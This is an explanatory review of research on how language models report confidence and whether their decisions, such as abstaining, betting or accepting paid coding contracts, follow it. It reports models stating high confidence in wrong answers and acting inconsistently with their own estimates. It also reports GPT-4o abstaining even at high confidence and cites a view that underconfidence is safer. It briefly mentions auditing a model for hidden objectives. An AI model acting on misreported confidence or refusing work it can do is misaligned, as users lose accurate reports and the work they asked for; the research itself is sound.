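Choosing from a list can improve accuracy even when the list omits the right word often enough to make confidence reports badly calibrated. Assuming nothing else changed, Qwen3-8B would name the right word as often in forced choice as in free text if the list contained it in 64% of cases (0.414/0.646). By the formula, its reports of 90% confidence would then be right only about 58% of the time.

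Judging each option separately means the probabilities don't have to sum to 1, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Munot asked the decision models a yes-or-no question about each option, such as whether a passage supports the answer. The ECE was 3 to 9 points, but many of the answers were easy rejections of wrong options. Without the answers below 10%, the ECE was 8 to 18 points. The models ranked all the right options above all the wrong ones in 42% to 76% of cases, compared with 52% to 85% when they saw the full list. Seeing the alternatives together may help a model compare them, even if the resulting probabilities are harder to interpret.

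A hospital can estimate $r$ from its own records by counting how many past reports ended up with a team that was not on the list. It can then add that team or lower the reported confidence to match. Someone who uses an activation oracle to look for a hidden objective has no such records and usually can't list the possible answers in advance. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing. They recommend checking the most confident free-text answers first in this case, since their order is more useful than their exact probabilities.

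## Ways of asking a system for its confidence

The activation oracles' confidence was much better calibrated when researchers took it from the probability the oracles assigned to the text of their answers than when the oracles wrote it as a number. The method used to obtain a confidence figure can therefore matter as much as the system.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which city became the UK's first European City of Culture in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow, but the model answered "York" and stated a confidence of 85 out of 100. All the common methods of measuring confidence can be applied to this answer. The 85% and the probe's 66.5% below come from the experiment, and the other figures are invented to show the calculations.

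### Five methods and one question

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "York" a token probability of 0.52 as the first token of its answer. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "The city was" has a probability of 0.2 and "York" then has a probability of 0.52, the full answer has a probability of about 0.10, although it makes the same claim. Averaging over the tokens reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

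A high token probability may also mean only that the words go together well. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word follows naturally from the ones before it but the sentence is false. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem when models reasoned in writing about multiple-choice questions. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the letter C mostly reflects that sentence.

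Asking for verbal confidence avoids both problems, because the number refers to the claim rather than its wording. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence. Xiong and colleagues also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning first, for several guesses with a probability for each, and for a confidence in every step. They multiplied the step confidences together, so five steps at 90% each give 59%. Another version shows the model the answer in a new conversation and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.

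A model can also give its confidence as a phrase, but someone then has to convert the phrase into a probability. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If a model answers "York, I'm fairly sure", a developer needs records of how often its "fairly sure" answers have been right to give the phrase a definite probability.

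A third method shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True". If "True" gets 0.63 and "False" gets 0.27, the confidence is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 70%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced this method in 2022. The method gives "York" and "The city was York" a similar confidence because it uses the probability of the verdict on the answer, not the probability of the answer's wording.

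The fourth method asks the same question $M$ times with some randomness and counts how often the sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the answer $\tilde{Y}$ being rated:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}.$$

If a model answers the same question ten times, giving York six times, Glasgow three times and Liverpool once, the confidence in York is 60%. With ten samples, this figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points would take about a hundred samples. A model that has learned a wrong fact may also repeat it every time, which would give the wrong answer a confidence of 100%.

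The last method uses a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, called a *probe*. Xi and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 trivia questions, marked the answers, and recorded the activations $h$ just before each answer began. They then fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

matched the marks as closely as possible. For the York answer, $w\cdot h + b$ was about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.665.

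| Method | Confidence in "York" | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 52% | None | Token probabilities |
| Verbal confidence | 85% | A few more words of output | Text only |
| Probability of "True" | 70% | One short extra call | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten samples | 60% | Nine more answers | Text only |
| Probe | 66.5% | Marked examples for training, then very little | Internal activations |

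The choice of method often depends on whether the provider gives access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which commercial models return them. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens with GPT-4.1 and for none with GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it returns them for the top five, and only in some configurations. A hospital that uses one of these closed models usually has to choose between verbal confidence and repeated sampling.

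### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Kumaran and colleagues used to correct Gemma 3 12B's confidence, divides each option's score $z_i$ by a constant $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose York and Glasgow are the only options, with scores of 3.2 and 1.0. The difference is 2.2, and $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, so the odds on York are 9 to 1 and its probability is 90%. With $T$ = 2, the difference falls to 1.1, the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75%. This correction would be right if the model had answered correctly on 75% of past questions where its confidence was 90%. In practice, developers fit one value of $T$ to all their past cases, usually the one that gives the best logarithmic score.

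| Before scaling | After scaling with $T$ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |

Scaling doesn't change the order of the rows. If the model gave 90% confidence to a wrong answer and 80% to a right one, the wrong answer still comes first after scaling, at 75% against 67%. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows the same thing in real models with Platt scaling, a similar method that also adds a constant to the scores. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of token probabilities from 0.39 to 0.28, and AUROC stayed at 0.84. On the science questions of SciQ, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10.

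Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a question, but when a question has three or more options, it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose one question has two options at 60% and 40%, and another has one option at 64% and four at 9% each. With $T$ = 2, the leading options fall to 55% and 40% respectively, so the first question now has the more confident answer.

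A single constant also can't correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because it moves every confidence figure above 50% in the same direction. Xi and colleagues add that rescaling fitted to one set of questions transfers poorly to others.

### Comparing the methods on the same questions

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Each question set had 1,000 test questions. The table gives average results for five of the methods. *Sensitivity* measures whether confidence changes more between sampled answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A sensitivity of 0 means that "York" and "Glasgow" get the same confidence.

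| Method | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

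Verbal confidence had the worst AUROC of the five on both sets. The probe at the end of the question had the lowest ECE, even though it uses activations from before the model answered. Like the estimator in the paper's simulation, it can separate easy questions from hard ones but can't help choose between answers such as York and Glasgow. The study left out repeated sampling because its new measures already rely on repeated samples.

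Xi and colleagues compared a probe with verbal confidence in two reasoning models. They used 1,000 questions from each of four sets and sampled ten answers to each. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA, so the other three sets show whether it works on new kinds of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, verbal confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
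| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also beat verbal confidence on AUROC and the Brier score. For the second model, Ministral-3-8B, it did better on all three measures on every set. Qwen3-14B gave no usable confidence in 28% of its answers to NQ-open questions, while the probe produced a probability every time.

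The SimpleQA-Verified result is weak evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that stated 7% for every answer would have an ECE close to zero, and the probe's AUROC for Ministral-3-8B was only 0.63. The EntityQuestions result is stronger evidence. The probe's Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.196 for a system that always stated the average accuracy of 27%, so its probabilities carried information about which answers were right.

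Most of that information is about the question. When Xi and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly across samples, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. A hospital with an open model could therefore use a probe to decide which answers to check, but it would first need marked examples of the kind of question it asks.

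### How far wording and scale move the result

Small changes in the wording of an instruction make little difference to the confidence a model states in the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The standard deviation of verbal confidence across them was about 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA. This stability is only limited reassurance, because a model that always said 90% would also be stable, and verbal confidence hardly changed even when the answer did.

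Larger changes to the prompt have larger effects. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models with five prompts that differed in phrasing, order, format and examples, using 500 questions for each combination of model, prompt and question set. The table gives the results for five models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbal confidence | Difference |
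|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.286 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.358 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.416 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.540 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.582 |

Average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The difference in calibration between verbal confidence and token probabilities was smallest for Gemma-3-4B, but only because its token probabilities were badly calibrated too. Verbal confidence remained too high for every model when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1. On easier question sets, token probabilities usually had no clear advantage, and verbal confidence was often better calibrated.

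Sometimes a prompt produces no usable confidence estimate. With one phrasing, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies when asked whether film reviews were positive. It did much better with other phrasings on most question sets, so averaging over all the prompts would have hidden the failure.

How researchers calculate ECE from token probabilities can matter as much as the prompt. Some use the raw probability of the chosen option letter, and others renormalise it over all the valid letters. Switching between the two changed the ECE by an average of 0.149, and in the most extreme case lowered it from 0.891 to 0.066.

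Marking errors can also look like miscalibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning, but their program checked only the first character of each reply, and average measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 80% to 14%. Reading the answer from the end of the same replies recovered nearly all of the loss. Accurate confidence reports would have looked far too high under the faulty marking.

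The scale also affects verbal confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

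Dai and Wang then changed the range. Their main measure, the M-ratio, is hard to interpret because their formulas calculate both parts of it from the same confidence ratings. The table gives meta-$d'$ instead, which here measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
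| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the best discrimination for every model, although the gain over 0 to 100 was small. Better discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, so a developer who adopts the shorter scale still has to check its calibration.

Results were much worse with a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence. The models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which counts a report as confident only if it is more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On this scale even the lower cut-off is 96, so a habitual 95 no longer counts as confident. But the models clearly had trouble with unusual ranges. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's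 reports were well outside the range.

Some reasoning models report round-number confidences less often than ordinary chat models do. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models and 18% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures come from a single task, predicting how long people live.

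### Verbal confidence in models used as judges

Companies and researchers often use a language model to judge text, for example to decide whether a summary is faithful to its source. Hsiao tested two additions to the prompts for such judges. One is a warning that the model has been overconfident in past evaluations. The other is an instruction to argue that the statement is true, then that it is false, before deciding. He compared prompts with and without both additions on 2,700 examples from nine fact-checking tasks.

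The table gives calibration error in percentage points, using a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of cases. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones.

| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, with additions | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Balanced accuracy, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 81.7% | 79.3% |
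| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.3% | 83.0% |

All ten models in the full comparison became better calibrated. The five older ones, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost an average of 1.8 points of balanced accuracy, while the five newer ones gained 0.7, so advice about prompts based on tests of older models may no longer hold. The newer models' calibration error fell by less on average, though (3.1 points against 4.5), and GPT-5.4 remained worse calibrated than GPT-4.1.

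Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning, and arguing both sides had almost no effect by itself. The warning probably works a little like temperature scaling, by making reports of high confidence less common. It could therefore worsen the calibration of a model that is already underconfident, so a developer should check whether the model is overconfident before using it.

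Hsiao also compared verbal confidence with *G-Eval*, an established method that calculates a judge's rating from token probabilities. Earlier studies had favoured token probabilities. On summaries rated by experts, verbal confidence agreed with the experts more closely in each newer GPT model, while G-Eval's agreement went up and down. From GPT-5.2 onwards, verbal confidence also held up better on the more subjective qualities, such as relevance. This comparison covers only four OpenAI models. The models also gave a rating under one method and a true-or-false judgement under the other, so the result doesn't show that verbal confidence is better when everything else is equal.

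### How well recent models are calibrated

To see how difficulty affects overconfidence, Michael and colleagues asked their 11 models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and the age they had already reached. Each model also stated the probability that its prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the actual probability from American life tables.

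When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34% and the actual probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 81% and the actual probability was 92%. Their confidence rose with the actual probability, but too little, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the *hard-easy effect*.

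The five reasoning models did much better on this test than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident overall, stating 50% confidence when its predictions had a 54% chance of being right, while the older Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% when its predictions had a 53% chance. But the task is unusual, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

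*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including newer ones, on 200 private four-option questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, looking up particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A person with internet access and one minute per question also took the test.

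The table shows some of the results. Because Brier scores depend on accuracy, the table also gives the score each would get by always stating its own average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from stating average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
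| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, while Opus's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The human tester's confidence reports were the most informative, improving on the flat average by 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 55% every time. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better calibration. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

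Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On facts that models could hardly know, the best-calibrated models tended to state 25%, as if guessing among four options, but they were right more often than that. The researchers consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence, but it would lead a hospital to have a person check answers that the model could have handled alone. With 50 questions per category and only one human tester, small differences in the results mean little.

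A model can do fairly well on such questions and still misjudge what it can achieve on a long, open-ended task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026 the model gave a probability for each conjecture and then began work. The researchers later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the model had stated them badly.

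On the remaining 87, the average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, or 10%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The ranking of the forecasts was more useful than their values. The AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine solutions. A mathematician with limited time could have started with those 17. Temperature scaling would not have fixed the forecasts, because on a yes-or-no question it never moves a probability across 50%, and every forecast was 50% or higher. They needed a correction that can move probabilities below 50%, such as Platt scaling.

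The way the model chose the conjectures probably explains part of the overconfidence. It kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so conjectures whose chances it had overestimated were more likely to make the list. The study therefore doesn't show how well the model would forecast its success on problems someone else chose. The AUROC is also uncertain because it depends on only nine solutions, three of which came from one argument and two from another.

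## Whether decisions follow the confidence that was stated

A mathematician who reads a model's forecasts decides for herself which problem to try first. A system that acts alone makes such decisions itself, and it may not base them on the confidence it would report. The hospital's program could write "60%" beside a repair report and then act on the report regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

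A system can act more often when it is more confident and still use the wrong confidence threshold for deciding whether to act. That threshold must also rise when mistakes become more harmful.

### Abstention with and without a stated threshold

The most detailed evidence that models use their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which a Google DeepMind group published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The main results come from a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, and the group also tested Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B.

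In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers took the token probability of each chosen option and corrected it with temperature scaling. In a separate call, they showed each model its answer and asked it to state its confidence using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions. Its phase 1 confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it skipped than their difficulty, wording or the amount of relevant text in Wikipedia. The researchers fitted a curve to the choices and found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, which they call its implicit threshold. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, and on the fitted curve GPT-4o would still abstain about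 a quarter of the time at 97% confidence.

The 77% figure is unreliable because it depends on what else the fitted model includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients put the even point at about 56%. The prompt also misled the models by warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. It added that it was better to be safe than sorry. If GPT-4o assumed that one question in five had no correct option, an answer it would otherwise have rated at 80% should have been rated at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The threshold therefore doesn't show how cautious the model is without such a warning. But the warning was the same for every question, so it can't explain why GPT-4o mainly skipped those on which it had been less confident.

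Abstaining also improved accuracy less than it could have. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only 5 points more than when it had to answer all of them. Its confidence had a reported AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores follow bell curves, answering the same number of questions but choosing the ones with the highest confidence would have given roughly 94% accuracy. Even an AUROC of 0.70 would have given about 78%. GPT-4o tended to abstain when its confidence was low, but it did so inconsistently.

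In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by changing its internal activations as it answered 500 questions. They found the steering direction by taking the model's average activations on 25 questions where it had rated its answer much more probable than abstaining, and subtracting the average on 25 where it had rated its answer only slightly more probable, or no more probable. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

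This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence in the answer does. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may contain a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. They estimate that confidence mediated 67% of the effect, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which is very close to the behaviour they want to explain. Taking the direction from phase 1, where the model could not abstain, would help to separate doubt about the answer from the tendency to abstain.

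Phase 4 gave the models an explicit threshold, between 0% and 100%. The prompt told them to estimate silently the probability that their answer was right, to give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and its phase 1 confidence had about equal influence. But it didn't switch where the instruction said it should. The fitted equation gives these switching points:

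| Phase 1 confidence | Threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 82% |

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, the two columns would match. With 80% confidence and a threshold of 46%, it should always have answered, but it abstained half the time. The researchers suggest that it treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. Its silent estimate may also have been lower than the confidence the researchers calculated. We can't tell from its choices alone which explanation is right.

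If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one point of threshold. Among the other models, it offset 1.8 points for GPT-4o, 1.5 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

### Confidence measured before and after the threshold is known

The researchers also measured confidence during phase 4. They grouped GPT-4o's cases by threshold and confidence and compared abstention across the groups. When they used phase 1 confidence, abstention correlated with both confidence (−0.69) and the threshold (0.63). When they used phase 4 confidence, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11, so knowing the threshold as well as the confidence helped little in predicting whether the model would abstain.

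The phase 4 figure already reflects the decision, partly because it is the highest token probability among the four answers, and the option to abstain competes with them for probability. Suppose an answer gets 0.7 when the threshold is 20%. If a threshold of 90% moves 0.6 of the probability to abstaining, the answer can have at most 0.4, even if the model's underlying confidence in it has not changed. A manager who read the 0.4 as the chance that the answer was right would mistake the effect of a strict threshold for a lack of knowledge. She should therefore collect the confidence before the prompt mentions a threshold.

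The paper also concludes that thresholds leave the model's underlying confidence essentially unchanged, mainly because phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. But the researchers measured phase 1 confidence only once per question, before they mentioned any threshold, so the thresholds could not have affected it. The result therefore does not show whether the model's confidence changes once it is given a threshold.

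Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in phases 2 and 4 in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The decision to abstain therefore seems to draw on information that appears partly in a model's stated confidence and partly in its token probabilities.

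### Penalties that hardly change the decision

Tests with numerical penalties gave nearly the opposite result. In a test called RiskEval, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and asked for both a decision and a verbal confidence.

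Under the threshold formula, a model should answer if its confidence is above 9% at λ = 0.1, but only if it is above 99% at λ = 100. Both the stated confidence and the rate of abstention stayed almost flat across this range. Confidence should stay flat, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but abstention should have risen with the penalty.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the formula to the confidence the models had stated. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a system that never answered would score 0.

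| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the formula | Score, model's decisions | Score, formula's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
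| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The formula improved every model's score, but every score stayed below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. For GPT-5-nano, nearly all of the gain came from abstaining almost every time. The improvement is poor evidence that the stated confidence was useful on these questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often fail to act on their own uncertainty, but on this exam most of them stated high confidence in wrong answers. Qwen3-Next's average confidence was 94% and its ECE was 0.82, which implies that only about 12% of its answers were right.

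Overconfidence doesn't explain the models' decisions, however. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. At λ = 10, an answer with that confidence has an expected score of 0.51 − 10 × 0.49 = −4.4 points, yet the model usually answered. Its decisions were inconsistent with its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence was accurate.

At low penalties, the models' decisions usually agreed with the formula, but only because the models answered most questions and the formula recommends doing so. A model that always answered would get the same result. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

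### Bets, searches and disputed answers

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, looked for the same gap in three other kinds of decision. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the betting test, which used 366 questions, a model first gave its confidence that an event would happen, such as an AI company reaching $100 billion in revenue in 2027. A separate prompt then gave it the probability from forecasters on the website Metaculus and required it to bet up to $100 at those odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. All the models except Gemma 2 9B had picked the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so most of them could do the task.

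The models saw the market price only when they bet. It was a good reason to change their estimates, since at least 100 people had made forecasts on each question, but a sensible change would rarely reverse the bet. Suppose a model's confidence in "Yes" is 70% and the market price is 45%. If the model moves halfway towards the market, to 57.5%, it should bet less, but "Yes" is still the better bet. It should switch to "No" only if its new estimate falls below 45%. A model that adopted the market's 45% would have no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, it might pick one at random, and it would then contradict its first estimate about half the time.

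Learning the price can therefore explain the wrongly sized bets and some of the bets on the wrong side, but it doesn't easily explain why the GPT models contradicted themselves more than half the time. The prompt may have contributed. The published example of the betting prompt has only one worked calculation, which ends in a bet on "Yes", while the coin-toss prompt has one for each side. The models could also reason before betting, but one method of measuring their confidence limited their answer to a single letter. Their bets under two different goals for the winnings agreed closely, which suggests that they bet on a second, fairly stable estimate. Asking the models for a probability after showing them the price, but before they bet, would reveal that estimate.

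In the second test, models answered 400 trivia questions and were allowed to call a search tool only if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliable. Pal and colleagues divided the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less as confidence rose, which didn't require assuming a correct threshold for searching. A score of 1 meant a perfect ordering and 0 meant no relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to 0. Each group had only about 40 questions, so if a model seldom searches, one or two searches can change the order. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

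In the third test, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. The model should change its answer more often when it was less sure. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

The method of measuring confidence made a large difference. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when confidence was the probability that it would call its answer true, and 0.64 when confidence was the agreement among 100 sampled answers. The model's decisions were the same in both calculations, but by the first measure it defended the answers it doubted, while by the second it behaved fairly sensibly.

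Across all three tests, Pal and colleagues found little relation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted, with an average correlation of 0.17. Consistency averaged 0.61 when they measured confidence by sampling, 0.47 with token probabilities and 0.36 with verbal confidence. These averages come from different tests, because they used sampling only for disputed answers and only with three open models. For the same models and test, token probabilities averaged 0.41, so sampling predicted those decisions better, but the figures don't allow a fair comparison with verbal confidence.

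### Contracts that lose money on failure

Models came closer to acting on their stated confidence when they had to decide whether to accept paid work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a study partly from the research organisation RAND, researchers offered models nine contracts, one after another, to write short programs. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, so to maximise average profit, a model should have accepted any contract with a chance of success above 50%. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

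A model that accepted every contract would have earned nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract. All the models overestimated their chances of success, and their average estimates stayed above 50% even after they had seen themselves fail about half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

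Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that poor estimates caused most of the losses. They inferred each model's risk aversion from its decisions, which makes the test easier to pass than one with a fixed threshold of 50%. For example, a model that declined contracts it gave a 65% chance of success could count as rational but risk-averse.

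Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate also fell much more than its stated confidence. This could happen if most of its estimates were just above its threshold for accepting, so that a small fall in confidence changed many decisions. It could also happen if the model raised its threshold after losing money and barely changed its estimates. In that case, much of what it learned from failing would not show in its stated confidence.

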